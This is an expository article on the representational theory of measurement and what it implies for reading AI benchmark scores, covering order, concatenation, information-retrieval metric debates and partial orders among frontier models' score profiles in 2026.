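# The Representational Theory of Measurement and AI Capability Scores

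## What has to hold before a number counts as a measurement

The representational theory of measurement is a mathematical account of when numbers may stand for things. It starts from observable comparisons, such as one rod reaching further than another, one weight tipping a balance against another, or one tone sounding louder to a listener than another. Numbers may stand for the rods, weights or tones if these comparisons obey certain rules, called axioms, and the same relations hold among the numbers. Behavioural scientists and mathematicians worked out most of the theory in the second half of the twentieth century, partly in answer to physicists who held that nothing in psychology counted as measurement.

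Published capability scores for AI systems raise the same problem. If one system scores 80 per cent on a mathematics test and another scores 40, a reader may conclude that the first has more mathematical ability, or that it has twice as much. The percentages alone do not establish that the systems stand in a consistent order, which the first conclusion requires, or that something like addition holds for mathematical ability, which the second requires.

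### From test items to a percentage

A *model* here is the AI system under test. A *benchmark* is a collection of questions or tasks, called *items*, with rules for marking the answers. The most common score is accuracy, which *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines as the fraction of items on which the model's answer counts as correct under the benchmark's scoring rules. A *model-by-item matrix* is a table with one row for each model and one column for each item, recording which model solved which item (or how often, over repeated attempts). A model's accuracy is the average of its row.

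Researchers often work with a coarser table. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses one covering 4,395 models and 19 benchmarks. Each cell holds an average accuracy between 0 and 1, so the table doesn't show results for individual items. Zero is a less natural starting point for such a score than it looks, because blind guessing can earn more than zero. In one multiple-choice collection in that table, the subtasks offer between 2 and 19 options, and the scoring software takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so every item gets an answer. Blind guessing would earn about 50 per cent on a subtask with two options and about 5 per cent on one with nineteen.

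There is nothing wrong with a percentage score as a count. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, a handbook chapter for psychologists, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) include mental tests among the instruments whose readings correspond to no established quantity. The user of such an instrument can always claim only that it counts something, such as correct answers, and there is no logical objection to that claim. Suppes and Zinnes say the count is useful for prediction, since a test score may forecast success at college or in a job. The score is then justified by its forecasts rather than by a match between the numbers and a structure among the people who took the test. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, leave ability testing out of their survey because testers count correct answers, adjust the count statistically and supply no axioms.

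Some benchmark builders make no larger claim. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) presents its scores as observed performance and not as underlying competence. Others do want an amount. The statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rests on the supposition that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except where the benchmark is too easy or too hard for the model. A smooth S-shaped curve stands in for this pattern:

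score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>))

Here *C* is the capability of the model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark *b*, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one extra unit of capability raises the score to 73 per cent. A model three units above the difficulty scores 95 per cent, and one extra unit adds only about 3 points. So even if this formula holds, equal steps in percentage are not equal steps in capability outside the middle of the curve. *C* is itself an amount only if capability has the structure that subtracting *D* from *C* requires, and fitting a curve to the scores does not establish that it does.

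The gaps and ratios between scores also depend on the choice of items. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of items over levels of difficulty. Suppose model A solves 90 per cent of easy items and 10 per cent of hard ones, while model B solves 95 per cent and 50 per cent. On a benchmark with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, A scores 74 and B scores 86. If the mix is reversed, the same models score 26 and 59. B still leads, but the gap has grown from 12 points to 33, and B's score has gone from about 1.2 times A's to about 2.3 times. Anyone who reads the percentages as amounts must say which gap is right. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews safety benchmarks with a check that suits capability benchmarks just as well, which is whether the builders specify which real-world quantity the scores should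 measure, and whether differences between scores can be compared across models, benchmarks or time.

### Structures and the numbers that match them

The representational theory starts with the things to be measured, before any numbers are assigned. An *empirical relational structure* is a set of things together with the observable relations and operations among them. *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement* (Scott and Suppes, 1958) suggests thinking of each relation as the complete set of yes-or-no answers to one question, such as "Does this rod reach at least as far as that one?", asked of every pair of things in the set (or every triple, if the relation involves three). For AI, *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a set of systems with the relation "is at least as capable as", relative to a stated set of tasks.

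A numerical relational structure is the same kind of object with numbers for its things and with relations such as "greater than or equal to", or operations such as addition. A *homomorphism* connects the two structures: it is an assignment of numbers to things under which the observed relations hold among the numbers too. Write *a* ≽ *b* for "*a* has at least as much of the attribute as *b*". For that one relation, a function *f* is a homomorphism if, for every *a* and *b* in the set,

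*a* ≽ *b* if and only if *f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*).

The phrase "if and only if" sets two requirements. The numbers must reflect every observed comparison, and they must not imply any comparison that wasn't observed. A leaderboard violates the second requirement if it ranks one model above another when no observation supports that order. Two things may share a number, as two rods of the same length do. If no two things share one, the assignment is an isomorphism, a stricter condition than measurement usually requires.

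A *representation theorem* proves that any structure satisfying given axioms has a homomorphism into the numbers, which is a mapping that preserves the structure's relations. A *uniqueness theorem* proves how far those numbers can be changed while still preserving the relations. People can then calculate with the numbers and apply the result to the things measured. For example, a carpenter can add two lengths on paper to find how far the boards will reach end to end.

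However, Suppes and Zinnes point out that every finite or countable empirical structure has a matching numerical structure if contrived relations among the numbers are allowed. They therefore ask for familiar relations, such as order and addition, but admit that they cannot say exactly which relations qualify. In *Measurement Theory and Engineering*, Suppes makes the general point that a representation theorem is only as interesting as the class of structures used for the representation. For capability scores, the interesting claim is therefore that the ordinary order of the numbers, or their ordinary addition, has a counterpart among the models, rather than just that numbers can be assigned.

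### Rods, and why only the unit is free

Length is the standard example, and Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, use a set of rods to explain it. Lay two rods side by side with one end of each flush, and see which reaches beyond the other. That observation supplies the relation ≽. Then lay two rods end to end in a straight line, so that they form a longer rod. That is a *concatenation*, an observable way of joining two things that plays the part of addition. Write *a* ∘ *b* for the joined rod. A homomorphism must now satisfy two conditions:

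*f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*) if and only if *a* ≽ *b*, and *f*(*a* ∘ *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

To find the numbers, we choose any rod *u*, give it the number 1, and make copies that match it side by side. Two copies end to end must get the number 2, three copies 3, and so on. The result is a *standard sequence*, such as the centimetre marks on a ruler. To measure another rod *y*, we lay it alongside the sequence. If *y* reaches past two copies of *u* but not as far as three, its number lies between 2 and 3. To narrow this down, we join ten copies of *y* end to end. If they reach past 25 copies of *u* but fall short of 26, the number for *y* lies between 2.5 and 2.6. If a hundred copies of *y* exactly match 254 copies of *u*, the number is 2.54, as it is when *y* is an inch long and *u* is a centimetre long.

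Nothing in this procedure depended on the choice of 1 for *u*. Suppose that someone else has a different assignment *g*, which also preserves the order and the joining. If *N* copies of *y* reach at least as far as *m* copies of *u* but fall short of *m* + 1 copies, then

*m*/*N* ≤ *f*(*y*)/*f*(*u*) < (*m* + 1)/*N*,

and the same inequality holds for *g*, because it comes from the rods and not from the numbers. The two bounds lie 1/*N* apart. As *N* grows they close in on a single value, so the ratio of *y* to *u* must be the same under *f* and *g*. Every rod's number under *g* is therefore its number under *f* times one constant, *g*(*u*)/*f*(*u*). That constant is the change of unit, and it is the only freedom left. "This rod is 2.54 times as long as that one" is true in inches, metres and furlongs alike. (The proof that such numbers exist at all needs further axioms about joining, for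 instance that the grouping makes no difference and that no rod is infinitely longer than another.)

This result depends on the operation of laying rods end to end. Without it, rods of lengths 1, 2 and 3 could also be assigned the numbers 1, 4 and 9, since the squares are in the same order. The operation rules out the squares because the first two rods together match the third, but 1 + 4 is not 9. Even with the operation, the freedom to choose numbers is always relative to a prior choice of which arithmetical operation represents which observation. If multiplication instead of addition represented joining, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 would represent the same three rods correctly, because 2 × 4 = 8.

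### What order alone requires

Models do not come with an obvious end-to-end operation, so the modest case matters more for them. Take a finite set of things and one relation ≽. Numbers that preserve the relation exist exactly when it has two properties:

- It is *transitive*: if *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *c*, then *a* ≽ *c*.
- It is *complete* (some authors say connected): for any two things, *a* ≽ *b* or *b* ≽ *a*, or both.

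A relation with both properties is a *weak order*, a ranking with ties allowed. The relation ≥ on numbers has both properties, so numbers cannot represent a relation that lacks either one. Conversely, if the relation is a weak order, we can give each thing the number of things in the set that it equals or exceeds. If *a* ≽ *b*, then by transitivity *a* equals or exceeds everything that *b* does, so its number is at least as high. If *a* ≽ *b* fails, then by completeness *b* ≽ *a* holds, so *b* equals or exceeds everything that *a* does. The count for *b* also includes *b* itself, which the count for *a* does not, so *b* gets the strictly higher number.

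Suppes and Zinnes also prove the result for countably infinite sets, by assigning each thing in turn a fraction between those of its neighbours that already have one. The result can fail for uncountable sets. For example, if all pairs of real numbers are ordered by the first entry and then by the second, as a dictionary orders words, no assignment of single real numbers preserves the order. This exception doesn't apply to benchmarks, because they compare finitely many models.

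The uniqueness theorem for order is weak. It allows any strictly increasing transformation of the numbers, because higher numbers still go to the things that have more. Three models with scores of 40, 60 and 90 keep their order if the scores become 1, 2 and 3, or 40, 85 and 90. But the larger gap is between the top two models in the original scores and between the bottom two in the last set. If observations support only the order, then "the second improvement was bigger than the first" describes the choice of numbers and not the models.

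Percentages always pass the test for order if the relation is "has at least as high a percentage", because they are already numbers. The theorem is informative about models only when the comparison could have turned out intransitive or incomplete. Perrier raises this worry about "at least as capable as", because one system may do better than another on some tasks and worse on others, and then a single numerical scale may not exist.

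Transitivity can also fail when comparisons are too coarse to register small differences. A listener may judge tone *a* to be as loud as tone *b*, and *b* as loud as *c*, but hear *a* as definitely louder than *c*. R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, gave axioms for such cases in 1956. Scott and Suppes then proved that any finite set of things satisfying his axioms still has a numerical representation, in which one thing is definitely greater than another exactly when its number is higher by more than 1. Close benchmark results can be treated the same way. The gap between the first and second models may be small enough to be luck, and so may the gap between the second and third, while the gap between the first and third is too large. In such cases, we can no longer take every difference between the numbers as a difference between the things.

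In every case from bare order to the rods, a transformation of the numbers is admissible only if it preserves every relation that the numbers represent, so adding a relation to the structure, with the axioms that govern it, rules out some transformations. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an intermediate case. It preserves comparisons between intervals, but its unit and zero point can be chosen freely. So 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86. Perrier places leaderboards at the level of order, where A is better than B but nobody can say by how much, and he calls a capability score with meaningful intervals "hypothetical".

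### How the theory came about

In an 1887 essay, the physicist and physician Hermann von Helmholtz asked under what conditions numbers with units can express relations among real objects. According to Narens and Luce, his answer already had the form of the modern one. He made assumptions about an order and a way of combining objects, then proved that additive numbers exist and that only a multiplicative factor remains free. The mathematician Otto Hölder published an improved set of axioms in 1901. In the 1920s, Norman Campbell, a physicist who turned to philosophy, called measurement fundamental if it depends on no earlier measurement, and he held that fundamental measurement requires an observable operation of addition. He classed density, the ratio of mass to volume, as derived.

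This was a problem for psychology, because nobody can lay one sensation of loudness end to end with another. A commission of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, whose members included Campbell, debated the matter for years. In its final report of 1940, a majority declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible. The psychologist S. S. Stevens replied that any consistent rule for assigning numbers counts as measurement, and that the important question is which transformations preserve the information in the numbers.

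Campbell's case, as Luce and Suppes reconstruct it, rested on three claims: measurement needs a basis that experiment can confirm or refute, only concatenation provides such a basis, and psychology has no concatenation. Stevens thought the demand for an experimental basis too narrow. The representational theorists kept that demand and agreed that psychology lacked concatenation, but they denied that concatenation was the only possible basis. Their theory is therefore stricter than it may look to someone who knows only Stevens's list of scales. Besides a rule for producing numbers, it requires that the structure behind the numbers pass tests it could fail.

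Diez (1997), in *A Hundred Years of Numbers*, describes the two older lines of work as complementary. Helmholtz, Hölder and Campbell had studied the conditions that things must meet to be measured, while Stevens had studied how much freedom there is in choosing the numbers. The philosopher Patrick Suppes brought the two together in the 1950s. His 1958 paper with the logician Dana Scott defined a theory of measurement as a class of relational structures that all fit into one chosen numerical structure, which turned the old debate into a series of mathematical problems. In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey gave algebraic axioms for a kind of additive measurement that needs no concatenation. The first volume of *Foundations of Measurement*, by David Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky, gathered these results in 1971 and became the standard statement of the theory. Rizza (2025) treats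 that year as the turning point between early and later measurement theory, and adds that philosophers still have no satisfactory account of what the later results accomplish.

### Order, concatenation and conjoint structure

Three kinds of structure could support capability scores. An order has the weakest requirement, which is that some observable comparison between models be transitive and complete. Concatenation requires a way of joining two models into a third whose capability behaves like the length of two rods laid end to end. A *conjoint structure*, introduced by Luce and Tukey, requires no joining, only two factors that jointly produce an outcome. An example from later work is the appeal of a reward, which depends on its size and on the delay before it arrives. In a model-by-item matrix, the factors would be the model and the item, and the outcome would be how often the model solves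 the item. If the ordering of those outcomes satisfies the right axioms, the model and the item contribute to it additively, and the capability numbers carry information about intervals that a ranking of the models could not provide.

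## Which comparison between models a score reports

Numbers can preserve a relation only if someone can observe that relation without looking at the numbers. Rods can be compared in one obvious way, but models can be compared in several, and these comparisons have different properties. Perrier gives no procedure for determining whether one model "is at least as capable as" another, but the other relations in this table each have one.

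| Relation between models A and B | How to observe it | Transitive by construction? | Complete by construction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves every item that B solves | Compare their rows in the model-by-item matrix, item by item | Yes | No |
| A solves at least as many items of this set as B | Count the solved items in each row | Yes | Yes |
| A wins at least as many head-to-head votes as B | Show people both models' answers to the same prompts and tally the votes | No | Yes, once every pair has met |
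| A is at least as capable as B | No agreed procedure | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the count of items solved is guaranteed to be a weak order, meaning that it is transitive and ranks every pair of models, with ties allowed. "Solves every item that B solves" is transitive because set inclusion is, but it holds in neither direction if A and B each solve an item that the other fails. A majority of voters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates transitivity. "At least as capable as" is only hypothesized to be a weak order, and nobody can test this until some observable comparison stands in for it. When people quote percentages, they usually use the count as that comparison.

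### Percent correct as a count

Counts of solved items add just as the lengths of rods do. If a model solves 40 of 50 algebra items and 40 of 100 geometry items, and the two sets share no items, it solves 80 of the 150 items in total. The percentages don't add. They are 80% and 40%, and the pooled percentage is about 53%, because the larger set weighs more. Pooling sets that don't overlap corresponds to laying rods end to end, but it combines sets of items, not models or amounts of ability.

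Ranking models by how many items they answer correctly always produces a transitive order, because counts are numbers. This would hold even if coin tosses decided which answers were marked correct. The transitivity of a leaderboard based on percent correct is therefore not evidence that the models differ in a single capability.

The order can change with the items, however. Here is a small matrix in which 1 means that the model solved the item:

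| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A leads B four to three. If we drop items 3 and 4, B leads three to two. Adding two more items like item 5 instead also puts B ahead, five to four. Items that both models solve or both fail don't affect the lead, which depends only on how many items each model solves that the other fails. Choosing different items from a pool can reverse the order of two models if and only if each solves an item in the pool that the other fails. C cannot overtake A or B on any selection from these six items, because A and B each solve everything that C solves.

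Even with a fixed set of items, counting correct answers is only one way to order the rows. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that averaging treats every item as equally informative about capability. Some statistical models of test-taking give more weight to items that better separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Under such a model, two AI systems that tie on accuracy can receive different ability estimates from the same matrix because they failed different items.

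### How search researchers built an ordering

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have already worked through this problem for their own scores. They send a set of queries to a search system and have people mark each returned document as relevant or not. Each results page becomes a string of ones and zeros, like a model's row in the matrix except that position matters. An evaluation measure turns the string into a number. *Precision* is the fraction of ones, so it is calculated the same way as percent correct. *Reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, or 0 if there is none. The computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen objected early on that retrieval effectiveness has no empirical ordering, so any measure of it would be artificial.

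Ferrante, Ferro and Pontarollo (2018) set out to supply orderings in *A General Theory of IR Evaluation Measures*. One ordering rests on two operations that should improve a page under any score: replacing an irrelevant document with a relevant one, and swapping a relevant document with an irrelevant one above it. A page *s* ranks above a page *r* if some series of these improvements turns *r* into *s*. For example, 1110 ranks above both 1101 and 1011. But neither 1100 nor 1011 ranks above the other, because 1100 has its relevant documents earlier and 1011 has more of them. The usual measures never contradict this partial order, and they disagree with one another only about pairs of pages that it leaves unranked.

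To get from order to intervals, Ferrante and colleagues count steps. If every route from the worst page to the best has the same number of smallest possible improvements, each page gets the number of steps that separate it from the worst, and the distance between two ranked pages is the number of steps between them. They then check whether these distances form a *difference structure*, which has four axioms:

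- The distances form a weak order.
- Reversing the direction of two distances reverses their order.
- Adjacent distances add up consistently: if *a* to *b* is no greater than *a*′ to *b*′, and *b* to *c* no greater than *b*′ to *c*′, then *a* to *c* is no greater than *a*′ to *c*′.
- A smaller distance must fit inside a larger one from either end, with an actual page at the point where it stops. This is the *solvability condition*.

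A representation theorem then guarantees that numbers can be assigned so that their differences match the distances. Only the unit and zero point are arbitrary, so on this account a measure has meaningful intervals only if it is a linear function of the step count.

In a finite set, the solvability condition requires equal spacing. On pages with three results, reciprocal rank can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2 or 1. The distance from 1/3 to 1/2 is 1/6, so the condition would require some page to score 1/6, and none does.

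For a single query with documents marked only as relevant or not, precision and recall (the share of all relevant documents that the page contains) both pass the test. Most measures that depend on position fail. Rank-biased precision, which gives lower places geometrically smaller weights, passes only when each place counts half as much as the one above it. The page's relevance marks then form the digits of a binary fraction, so four results give sixteen evenly spaced scores from 0 to 15/16. This ordering is severe, since a relevant document in first place counts more than relevant documents in all the later places combined.

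Ferrante and colleagues also tested each measure on pages ordered by the measure's own values. A measure cannot fail to match that order, for the same reason that percent correct cannot, so the measures that failed did so on spacing alone. *A comment to "A General Theory of IR Evaluation Measures"* (2023) concludes that the statement "this measure is an interval scale" is incomplete until it specifies the empirical ordering. The same applies to leaderboards.

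### The dispute over equal spacing

The choice of numbers assigned to each rank can determine which system gets the better score. In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) give an example in which system A places the first relevant document first on one query and fourth on another, while system B places it second on both. A has the higher average reciprocal rank (0.625 against 0.5), but B has the better average position (2 against 2.5). They propose replacing each score with its rank among the possible scores, which makes the scores equally spaced. On several standard test collections, this changed an average of 25 per cent of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

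They also found that averaging can cause problems even for measures that pass. Precision and recall rank systems in the same order on every query, but the rankings based on their averages over queries had a rank correlation of only 0.86, where 1 would mean identical orders. This happens because recall divides by the number of relevant documents, which changes from query to query. Similarly, the ranking of models can depend on how benchmark results are combined. Suppose model A solves 9 of 10 items on a small benchmark and 40 of 100 on a large one, while model B solves 5 of 10 and 60 of 100. A has the higher average percentage, 65 against 55, but B solves more items in total, 65 against 49.

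Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, starts from much the same two rules for comparing pages but rejects the demand for equal spacing. In his view, pages are categories with only a partial order, and a measure assigns each page a number for its usefulness to some kind of user. That assignment needs only an outside justification. For example, a university might pay its four ranks of professor 700, 750, 850 and 1,000 dollars a week. It can average these salaries despite the uneven gaps between them, even though it cannot average the ranks. Likewise, he imagines a search company whose research shows that users value a page at one cent if the first relevant document comes first, half a cent if it comes second, and a third of a cent if it comes third. For those users, reciprocal rank would measure the value of a page.

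In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) reply that a good reason for choosing a number doesn't give the number the properties of a scale. The solvability condition is one of the axioms, and scores that violate it are at best ordinal. They also object to Moffat's everyday use of "meaningful". In measurement theory, a statement is meaningful if every permissible transformation of the numbers leaves its truth or falsity unchanged, however plausible or absurd the statement sounds. They apply this to the salaries too, and conclude that one cannot compute a mean salary.

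Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, responds to the equal-spacing rule with two physical examples. A beam balances at the average position of the weights on it, wherever they sit, and a ruler can measure objects that end between its marks. He also finds it odd that, under the rule, averaging the salaries would presumably become legitimate if the university introduced pay levels of 800, 900 and 950 dollars, even if none of the professors received them. The argument had practical stakes by then because reviewer guidelines for a 2023 conference had described reciprocal rank as difficult to interpret as an interval scale.

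Moffat is right about the salaries. Dollars add up whether or not any professor earns exactly 800 of them. Solvability ensures that a set has enough members for the proof to work, but things can be measurable without it. A set of three rods of 1, 2 and 5 centimetres violates solvability because it has no rod one centimetre shorter than the longest, yet a ruler can measure all three. But the search company's research is imaginary. Until someone carries it out, reciprocal rank has no unit that works as dollars do for salaries. Counting steps doesn't provide one, because it assumes that every step is worth the same to the user.

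Percent correct works like precision. Each additional solved item raises the score by the same amount, so a ten-point difference measures a difference in the number of items solved. Reading it as a difference in capability requires evidence that the items are worth equal amounts of capability, which would play the same role as the search company's price survey.

### What exactly is being ordered

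So far "the model" has stood for one definite thing. In practice, nobody observes a trained network solving an item by itself. Someone writes the prompt, sets how much randomness the network uses in choosing its words, and decides how many attempts to allow. For longer tasks someone also supplies a *scaffold*, the software that runs the network in a loop and gives it tools. Jo and Wilson write the result on item *i* as

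φ<sub>*i*</sub> = θ<sub>*i*</sub> + *s*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *r*(*h*) + *g*(*c*) + … + ε<sub>*i*</sub>,

where θ is the underlying capability on the item, *s* the shift due to the item's phrasing, *r* the shift due to settings such as randomness, *g* the shift due to context such as standing instructions, and ε random error. Repeating the test averages out only ε. The other terms are systematic, and a benchmark that phrases each question in just one way cannot separate the phrasing from the capability.

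These shifts can go in different directions in different applications. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) tested models inside business applications. The same configuration change raised accuracy at classifying users' intentions by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points in another and made no difference in a third. In an office-automation agent, the average number of actual changes made per run ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 depending on the model, and from 0.4 to 0.7 depending on the scaffold. Some of these comparisons rest on small samples or single runs, and the researchers don't claim that either influence is larger in general. But even the scaffold's effect, the smaller of the two in this agent, is large enough to matter when comparing similar models.

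Changing the number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two models, even if the models themselves stay the same. Suppose that model A always solves 60 per cent of the items and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30 per cent chance on every item at each independent attempt. If an item counts as solved after one correct attempt, A scores 60 however many attempts are allowed. B scores 30 with one attempt, 51 with two, about 66 with three and 97 with ten, so it ranks above A once three or more attempts are allowed.

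A score also depends on how the answers are marked. Grynets and colleagues checked 216 pieces of converted database code against a real database and could confirm that 108 were correct. They warn that a system can report more successes than an independent check confirms. A language model they used as a judge changed its verdict on 16.2 per cent of repeated items, even with randomness set to its minimum.

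One solution is to treat a score as ordering whole configurations, each consisting of a network with its prompt, scaffold, budget and marking rule. The relation is then observable, and ordering by count gives a weak order, but the result is no longer about the network alone. Grynets and colleagues take this approach. They store the context with every measurement, refuse to compare values from different contexts, and treat a tuned prompt as belonging to the pair of prompt and deployment.

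Ranking the networks themselves requires a rule for turning results from individual configurations into a ranking of networks. Taking each network's best result gives only a lower limit on what it can score, since someone may later find a better prompt or scaffold. Averaging requires deciding how much weight each configuration gets. Jo and Wilson do this for phrasing by assuming that its effects cancel out over the natural ways of asking a question. A stricter rule ranks one network above another only if the first does at least as well in every configuration considered. Experiments can refute that claim, but the rule leaves two networks unranked if each does better than the other in some configuration.

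## Models that cannot be ranked: partial orders and uneven profiles

Benchmarks, like configurations, can leave two models unranked. A model's *profile* is its list of scores on a fixed set of benchmarks. Model A *dominates* model B if A scores at least as high as B on every benchmark and higher on at least one. If each model beats the other on some benchmark, the two are *incomparable*.

Dominance is transitive, and two models can never dominate each other, so it is a *partial order*. It isn't a weak order, because that would require every pair to be comparable. Dominance uses only the order of the models on each benchmark, so stretching or squeezing a benchmark's scale doesn't affect it as long as the order stays the same. A ranking by average score may change, because averaging treats ten points on one benchmark as worth ten points on another.

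Here are three profiles, with three ways of averaging them:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Plain mean | Weights .5, .25, .25 | Weights .25, .25, .5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 50 | 63.3 | 67.5 | 60.0 |
| Model B | 70 | 65 | 55 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 61.25 |
| Model C | 65 | 55 | 45 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

A and B both dominate C, so C comes last whatever the weights, but A and B are incomparable with each other. A is ten points ahead of B on the first benchmark and five behind on each of the others. If the first benchmark has weight *w*, A's overall lead is 10*w* − 5(1 − *w*), or 15*w* − 5. A comes first if *w* is above one third, and B does if it is below.

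A's weighted average is at least as high as B's under every possible weighting exactly when A does at least as well on every benchmark, since a weighting can put all the weight on any one benchmark. More pairs of models can be ranked when the range of weightings is narrower. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), the benchmark comes with a fixed family of weightings that users may request. If every permitted weighting gave the first benchmark between 40 and 60 per cent, all users would rank A above B, even though A doesn't dominate B.

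### Why one number is not enough

A *chain* is a set of models in which every pair is comparable, such as A and C. An *antichain* is a set in which no pair is comparable, such as A and B. A *linear extension* is a complete ranking that keeps every dominance relation. Three models can be ranked without ties in six ways, two of which are linear extensions here: A, B, C and B, A, C.

Every finite partial order has at least one linear extension, so it is always possible to assign numbers that give a dominating model a higher score than the model it dominates. But a homomorphism must not add comparisons, and any numbers assigned to A and B add one, because one number is at least as high as the other even though neither model's profile dominates the other's.

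Giving incomparable models the same number doesn't solve the problem. If a model D scored 72, 50 and 40, it would be incomparable with B, which is also incomparable with A. All three would then have to share one number, but A dominates D and should have a higher one. The method fails because incomparability, unlike equality, isn't transitive.

Several numbers per model can represent a partial order that a single score cannot. Suppose A has the pair (3, 2), B has (2, 3) and C has (1, 1), and one model is above another only if neither of its numbers is lower and at least one is higher. These pairs give exactly the comparisons in the three-benchmark table. The *order dimension* of a partial order is the smallest number of complete rankings that together reproduce it in this way. For A, B and C, it is 2. If no benchmark has ties, the order dimension cannot exceed the number of benchmarks. It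 is 1 only if the models form a chain, the only case in which a single score can encode the dominance order.

### Frontier models in late 2026

The strongest models rarely form a chain. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model from September 2026, lists a score of 57.2 per cent for Astra on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, a collection of expert-written academic questions, and 65.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra leads by 97.6 to 87.8 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, though the set has only about 40 problems, so the gap is about four of them. Astra also leads on all 13 of the other capability benchmarks for which the page gives both scores, but Fable 5.1's lead on Humanity's Last Exam is enough to make the two models incomparable. The page also lists a composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Fable 5.1 leads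 by 65.7 to 61.2.

Newer models show the same pattern. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon a day later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares five models, and seven of its benchmarks have a percentage for each of them:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
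|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1 | 32.4 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 41.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9 | 56.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench | 51.4 | 31.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6 | 52.6 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
| OSWorld 2.1 | 89.3 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 66.1 | 61.5 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 61.8 |
| Chartography | 73.4 | 44.8 | 64.4 | 71.0 | 72.5 |

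Fable 5.2 dominates Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Astra, but not Carbon, which scores higher on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. None of the other four models dominates another, so they form an antichain. Only three of the ten pairs are therefore comparable, and 30 of the 120 possible rankings are consistent with those three comparisons (these are the linear extensions). Carbon can take any place in these 30 rankings, from first to last. The order dimension is 2, so two well-chosen numbers per model would preserve every comparison that the seven percentages support.

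Some of these incomparabilities may be due to chance. Opus 5.5 would dominate Fable 5.1 if Fable 5.1 did not lead by 0.3 points on AA-Briefcase. If two models were equally good at everything and chance alone decided each benchmark, one of them would win all seven in only one of 64 comparisons on average. Adding benchmarks makes dominance rarer, because a new benchmark can break a dominance relation but can create one only between models with identical scores on all the existing benchmarks. Anthropic also reports a rating for AA-Briefcase based on head-to-head comparisons, on which Opus 5.5 scores 1800 and Fable 5.2 scores 1785. Including this rating as an eighth row makes those two models incomparable as well.

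A reversal is therefore evidence of different strengths only if the gaps in both directions are too large to be luck. One such case comes from Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena results by the Chinese news site IT之家, lists Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on the general board in late November, by 1527 ± 10 to 1502 ± 8. On the web-page development board, Fable 5.2 leads by 1822 ± 15 to 1769 ± 15. The ranges don't overlap on either board. However, Fable 5.2 ran at a different effort setting on each, so strictly speaking these are two configurations of the same model.

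Composite scores can also disagree about which of two models with uneven profiles is better. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields, though they rate it poorly at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, and left out government and real estate. But the Artificial Analysis index still ranked Fable 5.2 first at its maximum effort setting, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. At the next setting down, the leading models tied.

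### How close the profiles come to a line

However, a large body of evidence shows that benchmark results mostly rise and fall together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a coding benchmark typically predicts the ranking on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as it predicts the ranking on another coding benchmark.

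Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on two reasoning benchmarks often agreed no better than rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Unlike the capability benchmarks, safety benchmarks often correlated weakly even when they were presented as measuring the same thing.
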